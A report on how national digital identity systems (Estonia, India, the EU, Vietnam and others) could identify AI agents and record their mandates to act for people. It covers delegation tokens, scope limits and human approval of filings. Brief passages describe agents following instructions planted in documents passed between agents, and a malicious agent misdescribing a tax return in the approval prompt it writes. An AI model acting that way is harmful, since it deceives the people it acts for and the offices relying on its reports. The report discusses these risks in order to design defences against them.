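# National digital identity systems and AI agents: what agents can do and who controls them

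## How national identity systems work, and what changes when software uses them

A national digital identity system lets a state establish who someone is without seeing them in person. It usually has a register of people, a number for each person, and a card or app they can use to prove their identity online. Many governments have added other shared systems around it for moving money, retrieving records and recording who may act for whom. In *Why AI needs digital public infrastructure to deliver for citizens*, Larson, Pande and Chatterjee call the whole set digital public infrastructure. The OpenID Foundation, which writes open standards for logins and credentials, reports in *OIDF presents at ITU-T workshop on digital ID and agentic AI* (2026) that more than 60 countries now treat digital identity as part of this infrastructure.

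The public-facing parts of these systems are designed for human users, but AI agents are starting to use them. An AI agent is software that uses an AI model to carry out tasks, such as filling in a form or paying a bill, without a person doing each step. The person or organisation it acts for is its principal.

### One tax return, seven layers

In September 2026 Mark Sawade, chief information officer of the Australian Taxation Office, told a conference that he expects people will eventually ask AI agents to file their income tax returns and pay what is due (*Can you do my tax?*, Information Age, 2026). Companies already sell agents that prepare returns. *Magnetic launches tax agent with accuracy guarantee* (Gaetano, 2026) describes one that, by its maker's account, handles nearly all the preparation of a US individual return. Filing is harder, because the tax office has to accept the software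 as entitled to file. Jonathon Thorpe of Services Australia, the agency that pays benefits, told the same conference that government lacks "the plumbing necessary for agentic identity". The identity infrastructure that agents need has seven layers.

The tax office first needs to know whose return this is, so it uses an identifier, a number or code that identifies the person a record is about. Every Estonian resident has an eleven-digit personal code, and the tax office, banks, pharmacies and schools all file their records under it. The code appears on invoices and class lists. *Built for Delegation* (Ilves, 2026), a personal essay on the Estonian system, compares the code to an address, because a stranger who learns it gains nothing.

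A credential is something a person presents to prove a fact, such as an ID card with a cryptographic key inside. It keeps strangers from using that person's identity. Authentication checks that whoever presents an identity is entitled to it, for example by requiring the PIN that unlocks the key.

Someone must also approve the return, which online means signing it digitally. The signer holds a private key and publishes a matching public one. Anyone with the public key can check that the private key signed this exact document and that nobody has changed it since. Estonians make more than 100 million legally binding signatures this way each year. A valid signature proves that someone used the key, but not that the principal read the form, which is even less certain when an agent prepares it.

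The figures on the return come from employers and banks, so the agent needs data exchange, a common channel through which one register can query another. Estonia's channel, X-Road, carries several billion queries a year, and Ilves says machines already make the overwhelming majority of them. For payment, India's Unified Payments Interface (UPI) and Brazil's Pix move money between bank accounts within seconds, and in UPI a payee can send a request that the payer approves or rejects in an app.

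The last layer is the mandate, a record of who may act for whom, in what matters, within what limits and until when. An Estonian accountant files a client company's taxes under her own identity, using rights the company has granted her, without needing the owner's login. Ilves counts more than 191 permissions that he can grant for tax and customs reporting alone. Each mandate is a row in a table that links the grantor's identifier to the recipient's.

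### Two designs

Countries build these layers in two broad ways. In one, every register uses the same identifier for a citizen, so the citizen authenticates once and the services get the rest of the information from each other.

The other kind of system relies on a credential that the holder carries and shows. An issuer, such as a transport ministry, signs a statement that Alice may drive, and Alice keeps it in a wallet app on her phone. A verifier, the service checking whether she may drive, can check the signature against a published list of issuers' keys without contacting the ministry. The World Bank's *Digital Wallets* (2026) describes two benefits. Alice can use selective disclosure to prove that she is over 18 without giving her date of birth. Issuers also cannot directly see where she uses a credential, whereas a central operator can track every access.

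Signed credentials are difficult to withdraw because verifiers presume them valid until they expire. To check whether the issuer has revoked one, a verifier needs an internet connection and a list to consult, and the check reduces the privacy that made the design attractive. The World Bank finds no consensus on how to handle this. The problem matters for agents because a mandate carried as a credential keeps working with every verifier that doesn't check for revocation, whereas deleting a mandate from a shared register can make the agent's next request fail.

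Another weakness of wallets is that their main protection relies on users deciding what to disclose, and people who face too many prompts stop reading them. The World Bank suggests that AI agents could take over the routine decisions. This might work, but the protection would then depend on how well the agent makes those decisions.

India, Estonia and China lean towards shared or state-run identifiers, and the European Union towards wallets, though no country fits its box neatly.

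India's digital systems are known for their scale. Aadhaar gives residents an identity number tied to their biometrics, UPI handles payments, and DigiLocker, an online store for official documents, had over 434 million registered users in 2024. Google Wallet now holds Aadhaar credentials too, according to Think Digital Partners' *digital identity global roundup 268* (2026), so India uses both designs.

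In Estonia, each person has one identification code that is used across services, and people routinely act for one another online. In June 2026, the prime minister announced plans to give AI agents their own official digital identities.

China's government runs the National Online Identity Authentication Public Service, which gives people a network identity number and certificate to use with participating online services, according to *worldwide digital id overview*, a survey by the vendor Regula. Abroad, China is better known for its "social credit" blacklists.

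The European wallet is a voluntary phone app for documents such as an identity card, a driving licence or a disability certificate. Daily Baltic's *EU digital identity wallet likely to launch in first half of 2027* (2026) quotes a Latvian official who adds that it won't be related to money, although EU pilots have tested payments. If the wallet excludes payments, an agent could use it to help prove who is filing a tax return but would need another way to pay.

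The number of countries issuing such credentials today is probably nearer ten than the usual figure of 43. That figure is the OpenID Foundation's June 2026 count of countries "issuing or actively planning to issue" verifiable credentials, the signed kind that a wallet holds. Hodges, the foundation's director, names five places where they are live in the slides behind the count, in *Human-Centric Digital Identity*: the United States, Japan, the United Kingdom, India and, in a trial version, Switzerland. The slides also describe the EU as on track for the end of 2026, but that is out of date. Every member state had a deadline of 24 December, and Euronews' *EU digital wallet* (2026) found in mid-September that three of the 27 had delivered. By early December the Latvian official thought practically no country would make it.

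### Impersonation and delegation

Software can already do most of an accountant's work on a tax return, but Ilves points out that the accountant is also listed in the register of permissions. When she files, the tax office can tell her apart from her client and see what the client allows her to do and when her authority ends. When an AI agent files through the client's login, the tax office's records show only the client.

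*OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, an internet standard by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues for passing access rights between systems, distinguishes impersonation from delegation. In impersonation, A receives B's rights within some context and is "indistinguishable from B in that context". In delegation, A keeps a separate identity, and everyone involved understands that A is representing B. Even if the borrowed rights are narrow, brief or good for a single use, A is still impersonating B if the service can't tell which of them acted.

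AI agents today often impersonate their users, according to *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a paper for the OpenID Foundation. It argues that agents should act by delegation instead. *AI Identity* (2026) attributes the impersonation partly to how developers use OAuth, the protocol behind the screens that ask whether an app may access your account. Developers who apply OAuth to agents unmodified end up either replaying the user's own access pass or giving the agent a broad, long-lived key. An agent that operates a web browser, clicking through the same pages a person would, bypasses these controls.

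People already act for others without identifying themselves. *Dirty Dozen tax scams for 2026*, a list of warnings from the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS), includes "ghost preparers", who fill in someone's tax return but refuse to sign it or give their registration number. An AI agent that logs in as the person it acts for looks much the same to the tax office, even when nobody intends fraud.

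Software makes the old problem worse, mainly because of how people instruct it. Pressing "submit" on a form is a clear act that a service can log. An agent may instead get a spoken sentence, a photographed invoice or a long email thread, and must work out what its principal wants. If it gets this wrong under the principal's login, the log shows a deliberate choice that the principal never made. An agent that shares its principal's credential is also hard to shut out without replacing the credential. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), a proposal for registering agents, points out that an agent with a mandate discloses less about its principal than one that needs the principal's full credentials to act.

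Delegation has drawbacks. Someone has to build the register of mandates, and every service has to consult it. A service that can recognise agents can also refuse them. If the official channel is slower than sharing a password, or allows less, many people will share the password, and the state will again see only the principals, not their agents. Delegation also won't catch a wrong figure that an agent enters while acting within its limits.

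### Who can control an agent

Once an agent is visible, five parties have some control over it. The principal grants the mandate and can withdraw it. The agent provider, the company or public body that supplies and runs the agent, chooses the model, can change it at short notice, and may handle the records the agent fetches. The shared system operator runs the common identity, payment or data-exchange system that carries requests, so it may be able to block an agent at hundreds of services at once. The relying party, here the tax office or the bank, decides whether to accept an identity or a mandate. The state writes the rules for the other four.

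One body can hold several of these positions. In the tax case, the state is both lawmaker and relying party, and it is also the operator where it runs the data exchange. Private firms also provide wallets. Google already stores Aadhaar credentials and also builds AI models, and the World Bank notes that the European Commission has left room for commercial wallets to seek certification as European ones. A single company could then supply the agent, the wallet that holds its principal's credentials, and the screen where the principal approves the agent's actions.

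### Questions to ask of a scheme

Liivak (2026), in *Why agent-compatible digital public infrastructure is the next investment governments cannot defer*, asks who is acting, on whose behalf, under what authority, and who is accountable. His employer, Nortal, builds such systems for governments, but the questions are sound. "Authority" covers several separate matters, so splitting it up gives six questions.

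1. Who is acting? A service should be able to tell that it is dealing with an agent, and which one. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) makes this the first of three things a third party should be able to verify, along with the human behind the agent and the permissions it holds.
2. For whom? This sounds trivial until an accountant's agent files for the accountant's client, or an agent hands part of the job to another agent. The record should still lead back to the taxpayer.
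3. Within what limits? *Overlaying Governance* (2026) treats delegation as a contract that fixes constraints and purposes as well as parties. A sensible tax mandate might cover one year's return and one payment up to a set sum, and leave out any change to the account that receives refunds.
4. Until when? A return is a yearly job. A mandate with no end date can outlast the principal's memory of having granted it.
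5. Who can stop it? Ask how fast a withdrawal takes effect, whether it reaches every service, and whether anyone besides the principal can order one.
6. Who pays for mistakes? The IRS holds the taxpayer legally responsible for what is filed, even when a ghost preparer wrote it. Thorpe asked what government's responsibility would be if someone set up an agent without the right guardrails, and he had no answer. Where a scheme is silent on this, the loss will most likely fall on the principal, who is usually the party least able to tell what went wrong.

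## Telling an agent apart from the person it acts for

Suppose Alice wants an AI agent to prepare her tax return. She can share her login with it, have a login service issue it an access token, give it a signed credential, or enter it in a public register of who may act for whom. These options run roughly from weakest to strongest. The tax office generally learns more about the agent at each step, but withdrawing permission doesn't get easier as consistently.

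### Four ways to let an agent in

If Alice shares her login with an agent, the tax office sees the agent's actions as hers. NIST's *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post from the US standards institute, describes giving agents personal and workplace passwords as already common. The same thing happens when an agent clicks through Alice's browser while she is logged in, or runs on her laptop under her user account. To remove the agent's access, she has to change her password and end any open sessions, which also cuts off everything else that relies on them.

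Services can't easily keep such agents out. South judges it nearly impossible to tell a screen-controlling agent's actions from its user's. A proposed internet standard called Web Bot Auth would help with agents whose operators are willing to identify them. The company running the agent signs each web request, so a site can check whose software is visiting. The signature contains no information about Alice or what she allowed, so the tax office could use it to direct agents to a proper channel but shouldn't accept a filing based on it.

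An access token is a piece of data that a login service issues once Alice has approved the agent. The agent shows it with each request, so Alice doesn't have to share her password. If the token names both Alice and the agent, the tax office can log both. Alice can withdraw her permission at the login service, but the tax office may keep accepting a token it has already seen until the token expires, unless it checks with the login service each time. Tokens can also be stolen. Many work for whoever holds them, and NIST notes that people often leave them unprotected in configuration files and logs. One remedy is to tie the token to a private key and make the agent prove with every request that it holds the key, so a copied token is useless by itself. In September NIST (2026) finalised guidelines on protecting tokens from misuse.

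A signed credential removes the need for a shared login service. Alice signs a statement that the holder of a certain key may draft her 2026 return until April, and the agent carries it to any service that can check her signature. Saavedra Martinez (2026), in *Interoperable Architecture for Digital Identity Delegation for AI Agents with Blockchain Integration*, calls such a statement a delegation grant and keeps it separate from the credentials that prove who Alice is, so she can end the agent's authority without touching her own identity. Before accepting a request, the service checks the following:

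- the credentials are authentic
- the agent controls the right keys
- every grant leads properly back to Alice
- the request fits the service's own policy
- the information about revoked grants is fresh

The last check needs a network connection, which is the usual weakness of signed credentials, and the design is still conceptual. The European wallet could carry a similar signed statement about a mandate, but EU rules provide the wallet for people and organisations.

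In a register, the agent has its own entry, linked to Alice's, and the tax office looks it up when a request arrives. Deleting the entry stops the agent at every service that checks the register. Estonia already lists accountants' permissions this way, so it is the natural place to try this with agents. However, the agents all depend on one operator, and they all stop if the register goes down. The operator can also refuse to list an agent, and can see from its logs which services Alice's agents visit. South distinguishes revoking an agent's access from removing its identity altogether, because a leftover registration can later be used to regain access.

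A register of AI systems wouldn't do the same job. The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to register them in a public database. *Law at the Speed of AI* points out that registration doesn't constrain what a system does when it runs, and that most agents probably fall outside the high-risk list. A tax office that checked the database would learn that a product exists and who makes it, but nothing about Alice.

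Tokens, credentials and registers can also be used together. A login service could look the agent up in a register and issue a token that lasts an hour, giving the tax office a short-lived permission backed by an entry Alice can delete. Older government systems that can't use tokens or registers can sit behind a gateway, which swaps the token for the password the old system requires. This avoids rebuilding the old system, but its log will show only the gateway, so the gateway's operator must record who acted.

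### The on-behalf-of token, field by field

The token that names both parties is known as an on-behalf-of token. This one is invented, though real systems use these field names:

```
{
  "iss":   "login.example.gov",
  "aud":   "tax.example.gov",
  "sub":   "alice",
  "act":   { "sub": "returnbot-83" },
  "scope": "income2026:read return2026:draft",
  "exp":   1803924000
}
```

The `sub` (subject) field identifies the user, and `act` (actor) identifies the agent. `scope` lists what the agent may do, here reading Alice's 2026 income records and drafting her 2026 return. `exp` is the expiry time, 6 pm UTC on 1 March 2027, written as seconds since the start of 1970. `iss` identifies the login service that issued and signed the token, and `aud` (audience) identifies the only service that should accept it.

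When returnbot-83 requests Alice's income records, the tax office checks the token's signature, audience, time and scope, then logs that returnbot-83 read the records for Alice. The tax office refuses if the agent tries to change the bank account that receives her refund, because no scope allows it, or tries to file her return, because this token only covers drafting. If the login service left out the `act` field, the same token would amount to impersonation, however narrow its scope.

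The agent field is only as reliable as the process that assigns the name in it. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a widely used way of connecting AI models to outside tools, has relied on a method that lets any software register itself and collect credentials. South warns that this produces large numbers of anonymous clients with no link to a real developer or company. "returnbot-83" could then be anybody's program. A national login service should insist on knowing which agent provider is behind the name. Because a provider can change the underlying model and keep the name, South wants the identity to include the provider, the model and its version. Companies such as Microsoft and Okta sell agent identity systems that businesses use internally, but these don't yet work well with one another.

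The other fields have limits too. `sub` holds only one user, which is awkward for a couple filing jointly, and South finds no popular protocol for an agent that serves several people with different permissions. Scopes tend to be coarse. It is much easier to write a scope for "pay" than for "pay the tax office up to 400 euros, once", though a newer extension called Rich Authorization Requests lets a token carry that sort of detail. Expiry is tricky because government paperwork is slow. If Alice's bank takes three weeks to send a statement, an hour-long token will expire long before then, so the login service has to let the agent renew it. In effect, Alice has granted the agent the power to renew, and she needs to be able to cancel that power.

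*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* addresses part of this problem by using separate tokens for the user, the agent and the delegation between them. The agent's token can then describe the agent's provider and properties in detail, and Alice can replace the delegation token without anyone reissuing the other two.

### When one agent passes work to another

Returnbot-83 might give Alice's payslips to a specialist agent, which asks a third agent to convert a figure from dollars. If each agent forwards the token it received, the currency converter can read Alice's income records and edit her return. Each agent should instead pass on only the permissions the next one needs, which technical papers call scope attenuation.

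| Agent | What it may do for Alice | Until |
|---|---|---|
| returnbot-83 | Read all 2026 income records, draft the return | 6 pm |
| Payslip reader | Read the records from one employer | 3.10 pm |
| Currency converter | Nothing at the tax office; it gets one figure to convert | — |

Each agent's permissions must be a subset of those of the agent above it and must expire no later than they do. The tax office must be able to check this for the whole chain back to Alice, because the payslip reader may come from a company the office has never heard of.

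An agent can shrink a token in two main ways. In the online method, returnbot-83 asks the login service for a smaller token for the payslip reader. The login service can refuse, see the whole chain and cut it off, but every handover requires a round trip. In the offline method, returnbot-83 adds restrictions to its own token without asking anyone, and the cryptography stops the next agent from removing them. This suits fast-moving groups of agents from different companies, but it makes withdrawal much harder. South finds no clear way to immediately notify agents further down the chain that hold offline tokens if Alice dismisses returnbot-83.

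The OpenID Foundation's Shared Signals Framework could speed up withdrawal by letting one service notify others of a revocation in near real time, provided they all implement it. South also suggests limiting the number of uses. A payslip reader limited to five requests can do no more damage than those five requests allow, however late the revocation arrives. This limit is attractive for a government service because it works even when notifications fail. The online method seems the better default for tax and benefits, where an extra second per handover hardly matters.

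The token exchange standard by Jones and colleagues allows the payslip reader's token to nest one agent inside another, so the tax office can see that the payslip reader is acting and that it received the job from returnbot-83. But under the standard, the earlier agents are listed for information only, and services are to base access decisions on the current one. A tax office that wants to reject any chain that passed through a banned provider would need its own rule.

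Narrowing an agent's scope also doesn't stop it from returning bad information. The payslip reader can't access Alice's return, but it can give returnbot-83 a wrong salary or a document containing planted instructions. Returnbot-83 may then enter that salary or follow those instructions with its own wider permissions. Every token in the chain and every log entry would still be valid.

### Tying a person's approval to one action

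Some steps should require a person's approval even when the agent already has permission, and filing the return is probably one. Under an existing login standard, Client Initiated Backchannel Authentication, the agent sends a request, the login service passes it to Alice's phone, and the agent can do other work until she answers. The request can include a message such as "File 2026 return, 312 euros due", so that she approves only that filing.

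The standard lets the agent supply that message. An agent that has misread Alice's payslips will describe the return wrongly by mistake, and a malicious one will do so on purpose. The tax office should therefore write the summary itself, from the form it received.

Frequent prompts wear people down here, as they do with wallets. NIST compares the problem to an attack in which criminals send login prompts to someone's phone until the victim taps "allow" to make them stop. An agent can create the same habit without any bad intent. South gives the example of an advertising agent that turns a single instruction into hundreds of actions within seconds, far too many for anyone to approve. The usual solution is to allow routine steps within preset limits and prompt the person only for unusual or serious ones. For Alice, that might mean one prompt when the agent files and another if it ever asks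 to change her bank details.

Google's Agent Payments Protocol takes a similar approach to shopping. The user signs a general instruction, and later signs the specific purchase the agent has found. For tasks approved in advance, the agent can sign the purchase itself if it exactly meets the conditions in the instruction. This is convenient, but the second signature then proves only that software judged the conditions met.

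Benjamin, Jain and Nandakumar (2026), in *Binding Biometrics with AI Agent Identifiers for Delegation of Authority*, build the person's face into the permission itself. Their scheme, BIND, turns the agent's identifier and scope into a string of bits, *A*, with enough redundancy that a decoder can repair it if some bits flip. A fresh scan of Alice's face becomes a second string, *F*, of the same length. Combining the two with exclusive-or, which flips a bit of *A* wherever *F* has a 1, gives the main part of the token that the agent carries:

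*S* = *A* ⊕ *F*

To use it, the agent presents *S* to an identity provider, which holds the string *F′* from the face Alice enrolled earlier. The provider computes

*S* ⊕ *F′* = *A* ⊕ (*F* ⊕ *F′*)

Two scans of the same face differ in few bits, so *F* ⊕ *F′* is mostly zeros, and the decoder can correct the remaining errors and recover *A*. In the main setting, it can correct about one wrong bit in seven. A stranger's face produces too many errors, so the output is meaningless. A single operation therefore checks that the approval came from Alice's face and recovers which agent she approved and for what.

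Benjamin and colleagues tested this on three standard sets of face photographs with three face-recognition models. The best run used a 1,024-bit string for the agent and scope, and accepted 96% of genuine matches and no false ones. The same configuration accepted 93% of genuine matches and 0.12% of false ones on another set, and 89% of genuine matches on the third. Longer strings leave room for a more detailed mandate but lowered the acceptance of genuine matches, to between 76% and 85% at 4,096 bits. One setting with weaker error correction accepted 7.8% of false matches.

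So the best run rejects one genuine approval in 25, which is tolerable if Alice can try again. It accepted no strangers, but the published rates for that photo set are all multiples of 0.2%, which suggests only about 500 comparisons between strangers. Zero errors in 500 comparisons is compatible with a true error rate as high as about 0.6%. A country with millions of people needs a much lower rate.

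Benjamin and colleagues leave a fuller security analysis to future work, and the basic design seems to have a real hole, because the identity provider stores everyone's face string unprotected. Everything else that goes into an approval comes from public keys and details the agent already has, so the provider, or anyone who stole Alice's string, could forge her approval for any agent. The scheme is meant to stop Alice from denying what she approved, but this flaw would give her a fair case for denying it. The scans are also inconvenient when an agent creates helpers partway through a task, since it must go back to Alice for another scan each time, so the paper suggests requiring this only for critical tasks.

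A private key on Alice's phone, which she unlocks with her face, seems to be the better option for now. Her face data never leaves the phone, and the signature still covers one specific action. The FIDO Alliance, the industry group behind passkeys, is exploring ways to bind an agent's own key to a user's identity, though NIST describes that work as early. *Agents are going rogue* (McConvey, 2026) also lists GLEIF, which oversees a global system of company identifiers, and the face-verification firm iProov among those building ways to verify agents and get human approval.

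### What the rules cover so far

*Law at the Speed of AI* (November 2026) claims that no digital identity framework now in force covers AI agents. This seems right for the jurisdictions the paper surveys: Australia, Singapore, India, Vietnam, the United States and the European Union. Australia's Digital ID Act, for example, deals only with verifying individuals. Singapore comes closest to having a place for agents, because its Corppass system already lets a company authorise particular staff to act for it. A footnote mentions that Estonia is testing identity codes for AI, but this doesn't contradict the claim because it is only a trial.

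The survey doesn't cover China. The paper also argues for its own registry scheme, which a gap in the law would help justify. Its claim covers only national frameworks, and companies already give agents identities on their internal systems. Nothing in the survey suggests that a tax office would break the law by accepting an on-behalf-of token, but it would have no rule on who must recognise the token or who pays when something goes wrong.

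The United States has no federal digital identity statute, so it relies heavily on NIST's guidelines, which do not yet cover agents. NIST's *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026), a concept paper from February, asked industry basic questions such as what information should identify an agent, whether that identity should be fixed or temporary, and how to issue and revoke its keys. It drew more than 600 formal responses, according to Identiverse's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, a conference notice. NIST has since published a summary of the comments and two blog posts, the second of which was Booth's *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026) in late October. But in mid-November, NIST's cybersecurity centre was still soliciting comments on what its project page, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*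 (the centre now writes "SI", for super intelligence, instead of AI), described as a potential project.

The project's scope is a bigger problem for governments than its pace. Hogan Lovells' *Shaping the future of AI security*, a law firm's summary, notes that the project mainly covers companies managing agents on their own systems. It isn't aimed at external agents from untrusted sources, though later versions may be. Alice's agent is an external agent when it arrives at a tax office, and the office may have no reason to trust its source. NIST says consumer agents are the harder case because a company has little or no control over the identity of an agent its customer brings. The US government hasn't settled how to identify its own agents either. In August, US intelligence official Doug Cossa said it had no unified system across agencies for establishing an AI agent's identity, according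 to PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026).

Vietnam may get there sooner, by a different route. Its current rules give electronic identities to citizens, foreigners and organisations through an app that the Ministry of Public Security runs. On 26 October the minister tabled a 46-article draft law that would extend identification to things, including vehicles, property, transactions, software and digital services, according to Viet Nam News' *Public security ministry proposes new law to tackle online fraud* (2026). The government calls identifying "everything" an urgent need, according to Báo Điện tử Chính phủ's *Nhằm xử lý triệt để tài khoản ảo, lừa đảo trực tuyến* (2026). The draft's five groups of entities don't name AI agents, though "software" would presumably include them. The National Assembly was debating the draft on 4 November, according to Báo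 Điện tử Chính phủ's *Định danh điện tử phải gắn với bảo vệ quyền riêng tư* (2026), whose headline ties electronic identity to privacy protection.

*Law at the Speed of AI* adds that the draft would make each piece of software linkable to the identity of its owner or lawful manager. This would help with fraud and with finding someone to hold responsible, but it wouldn't establish a mandate. The owner of returnbot-83 is the company that makes it, but the tax office needs to know that it is acting for Alice and what she allowed. Vietnam would need a separate record of permissions. The draft also puts the identification system under a security ministry, which would then hold a log of what people's software does.

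### Permanent identities or short-lived permissions

Giving every agent a permanent identity would let a service look up an agent's history, ban it after misconduct, and trace an old filing to the software that made it. Driving licences and company numbers work this way.

Agents are less stable than drivers or companies, though. A person may run dozens, many of them for a single task. If a million people each had thirty agents and replaced them monthly, the register would gain 360 million entries a year. Most would be useless within weeks, and any that nobody deleted could give an attacker a way in. The recorded history would also be misleading, because an agent with a spotless record may have just been given a new model. And a permanent identifier that follows an agent from clinic to bank to tax office lets anyone who pools the logs track Alice too.

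Short-lived permissions avoid most of this. They suit agents that exist briefly, they limit the damage from theft, and nobody has to remember to delete them. Some corporate systems already give each running program an identity that expires and renews automatically, but these systems depend on controlling the machines the programs run on, and a tax office can't control Alice's laptop or a foreign data centre. Short-lived permissions also leave little evidence. If an agent that existed for eleven minutes in March filed a false return, an investigator in October needs a record that outlasts the agent.

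The sensible compromise is to make the accountable parties permanent and the agents temporary. The register would list Alice, the agent provider, and the mandate between them. Each running agent would get a token for an hour or a day, with its own serial number and the model version, and the login service would record which serial number it issued under which mandate. Alice would manage perhaps a handful of mandates instead of hundreds of agents. South describes a similar model, among several, in which the agent's identity derives from the user's and can't exist apart from it.

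A register of agent providers gives those providers a lot of power, since a person whose provider isn't on it can't delegate at all. This would most affect people who run an open model on their own computer, with no company behind it. The register could let them sign up as their own provider and take responsibility for whatever their agent does. If it doesn't, they will probably give the agent their password.

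## Estonia: adding agents to an existing register of permissions

Estonia has for years kept records of who may act for whom, while most countries that want such a register would have to build one. The Estonian government now wants to add AI agents to these records. Adding an entry for an agent is easy, but a dispute broke out in autumn 2026 over how a piece of software could prove that it is entitled to use its entry.

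### A public number and private keys

The first digit of the eleven-digit personal code gives the holder's sex and century of birth, and the next six give the date of birth. Three more digits distinguish people born on the same day, and the last is a check digit that catches typing errors. The code of a woman born on 8 March 1985 starts with 4850308, so anyone who reads it learns her sex and age.

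They can't do much else with it. Ilves, a former chief information officer of the Estonian government, argues that this is why Estonia has no real trade in stolen numbers. American companies have often accepted a Social Security number as proof of a caller's identity, which makes the number worth stealing.

Estonians prove their identity online with private keys. The chip on an ID card holds two, one for logging in and one for signing, each with its own PIN. When Alice logs in to the tax portal, the portal sends her card a random number and the chip signs it. The portal then checks the signature against a certificate, which is a signed statement that the key belongs to the person with a given personal code. It also checks with the issuer that the certificate is still valid. People who dislike card readers can use Mobile-ID, which keeps the keys on a SIM card, or Smart-ID, an app that splits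 each key between the phone and a server so that neither can sign alone. Ilves puts the number of logins at nearly 500 million a year, or about one a day for every resident.

All three methods identify a person by the same code. Someone who loses a card gets new keys but keeps all their records and permissions, because the registers file these under the code.

### How a request crosses X-Road

A shared number would be riskier if all the records were in one database. Each Estonian agency keeps its own, although Estonians still argue about which databases the state may combine. X-Road, in use since 2001, carries queries between agencies, such as a police officer's check on whether a driver has a valid licence.

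1. The officer's program sends the question to the police's own security server, a gateway that X-Road members use to reach each other. The request names the police system, the service it wants and the officer's personal code.
2. The police server signs the request with the police's key, logs it, and sends it encrypted to the transport office's security server.
3. The transport office's server checks the signature, and checks that the office has allowed this police system to use this service. It then logs the request and passes it to the licence register.
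4. The answer goes back the same way, under the transport office's signature.

Each side has signed and time-stamped evidence of the exchange, so neither can easily deny it later. The Estonian Information System Authority, which operates X-Road, runs a central server that distributes the lists of members and trusted certificate issuers. The questions and answers don't pass through that server, so the authority can't read them there. But the authority can remove a member from the list, which would cut that member off from all the others.

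X-Road reliably establishes which organisation sent a request, but it is much less reliable about which person made it. When the police query the transport office, for example, the police fill in the officer's code and the transport office has to trust it. If an agent logs in to a portal as Alice, the portal will put Alice's code in every request it sends, and each agency that receives one will log her as the requester. The message format has an optional field for a represented party, so a request could carry both the agent's code and Alice's. The harder problem is for the portal to detect that it is dealing with an agent.

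Logs help citizens only if they can see them, and since 2017 Estonians have been able to look up on the state portal which agencies viewed their data. Daily Baltic's *Estonia moves to expand data tracker to 300 databases* (2026) reports that Liisa Pakosta, the justice and digital affairs minister, credits the tracker with helping to find several cases of misuse and a cyberattack, but it quotes no independent evaluation. Agencies join voluntarily, and the tracker covers only 22 databases. A bill the cabinet approved in late November would extend it to about 300, including those of the police and the Internal Security Service, though people under surveillance would be told only after the proceedings ended. The tracker would be an obvious place for Alice to see what her agent had read, but at present it would show her nothing from most databases.

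### An accountant's mandate, then an agent's

Suppose Alice owns a small bakery and hires an accountant, Kadri. Alice logs in to the Tax and Customs Board's portal on the bakery's behalf, enters Kadri's personal code, and picks the permissions Kadri needs. She might let Kadri file the monthly VAT return and see the tax balance, but nothing more.

When Kadri logs in with her own card, the portal finds the bakery among the companies she may represent and offers her only the functions she has permission to use. If Alice dismisses Kadri, Alice removes the permission, and Kadri's card still works for her other clients.

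Estonians use the same arrangement outside tax. Parents can see a child's prescriptions, and adults can manage an elderly parent's affairs through the health portal. On a company bank account, one employee may have view-only access, another may prepare payments, and only a board member can approve payments above a set sum. The bank's version is probably the closest to what an agent needs, since it separates preparing payments from approving them and sets a monetary limit. The state also has a shared service, Pääsuke, for managing and checking such rights across the public services connected to it.

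Suppose Kadri retires and Alice wants an AI agent to do the VAT. She can't give the agent Kadri's old permissions, because the form requires a code and the agent doesn't have one. Currently, the agent would have to work through Alice's own login. Ilves calls the two columns of codes in the mandate table "the entire logic of the agent ID".

If the agent had a code, Alice could enter the agent in the register in Kadri's place. She might give it permission to prepare the VAT return but not to submit it. The agent would draft the return under its own code, and Alice would check it and submit it with her own PIN. If the figures were wrong, the board could at least see that the agent had entered them and Alice had approved them.

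| | Kadri | An agent |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier | Personal code | A new linked code |
| Login | ID card, Mobile-ID or Smart-ID | In dispute |
| Permission | An entry under her code | An entry under the linked code |
| Signature | Her own key and PIN | In dispute; a person could sign instead |
| Withdrawal | Alice deletes the entry | Alice deletes the entry |

### From an announcement to a bill

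The Estonian Government made the plan public in June 2026 in *Estonia to become first country to create digital identities for AI agents* (2026). Eesti.ai, an advisory board that Prime Minister Kristen Michal set up, had agreed on it at its second meeting, and Michal backed it. Agents would be able to act for people, companies or organisations, who could restrict them to viewing data, preparing a document, drawing up a payment, or acting within a financial limit. Michal said he wanted Estonia to shape a standard for the next digital age, and that it would have to act quickly to be first.

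*Estonia to become first country to issue ID codes to AI agents* (2026), from the public broadcaster's ERR News, reported the same plan and included a post in which Michal called the code "an AI personal identification code". Foreign papers took such language literally. Ilves quotes a Bloomberg headline about granting "AI bots legal rights", and a former Estonian minister who mused in a national daily about the first official non-human member of society. Ilves says nearly all of this misunderstood what the state was building. Nobody was proposing to give agents new rights or legal personhood.

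His own essay from August, which he marks as personal reflection and not government policy, sets out the design then under discussion. A person, and perhaps a company, would ask for a linked code in the same format as a personal code, but from a visibly different series and held in a separate register. The working assumption was that these codes would begin with 9, which is free because the existing scheme uses 1 to 8 for the two sexes across four centuries. Because the format is the same, old databases can store the new codes in their existing fields. Some software will probably still have problems, because programs that read a birth date and sex from the first seven digits won't find either.

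Ilves describes the linked code in this design as a digital twin of the person, to which one or many agents and their permissions attach. He takes the reason from Taavi Kotka, another former government chief information officer, who argues that people who keep changing agents need one separate identity to entrust to whatever software they are using. The drawback is that the tax board could tell from the code alone only that Alice's software was calling, not whether it was a well-tested bookkeeping agent or something she installed yesterday. If she cancelled the code to stop one agent, she would stop all of them.

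Liina Vahtras, the minister of economy and industry, was in charge of the bill. She used to run e-Residency, Estonia's scheme for giving foreigners an Estonian digital identity. In September, she argued in *Before we power businesses with AI agents* (Vahtras, 2026) for a registration framework to close what she called an accountability gap.

Her draft law allowed only 12 days for comment, according to *Министр экономики хочет ускорить принятие закона об ИИ-агентах, критики призывают к осторожности* (2026) in Деловые ведомости, the Russian-language edition of the business daily Äripäev. By 19 October practitioners, state agencies and lawyers had criticised it, while the other ministries had kept quiet. No ministry approved the draft by the deadline. The only government body that did was the State Chancellery, which supports the government and the prime minister, according to Daily Baltic's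 *Experts warn Estonia’s AI agent registration plan is dangerous* (2026), which draws on ERR's reporting.

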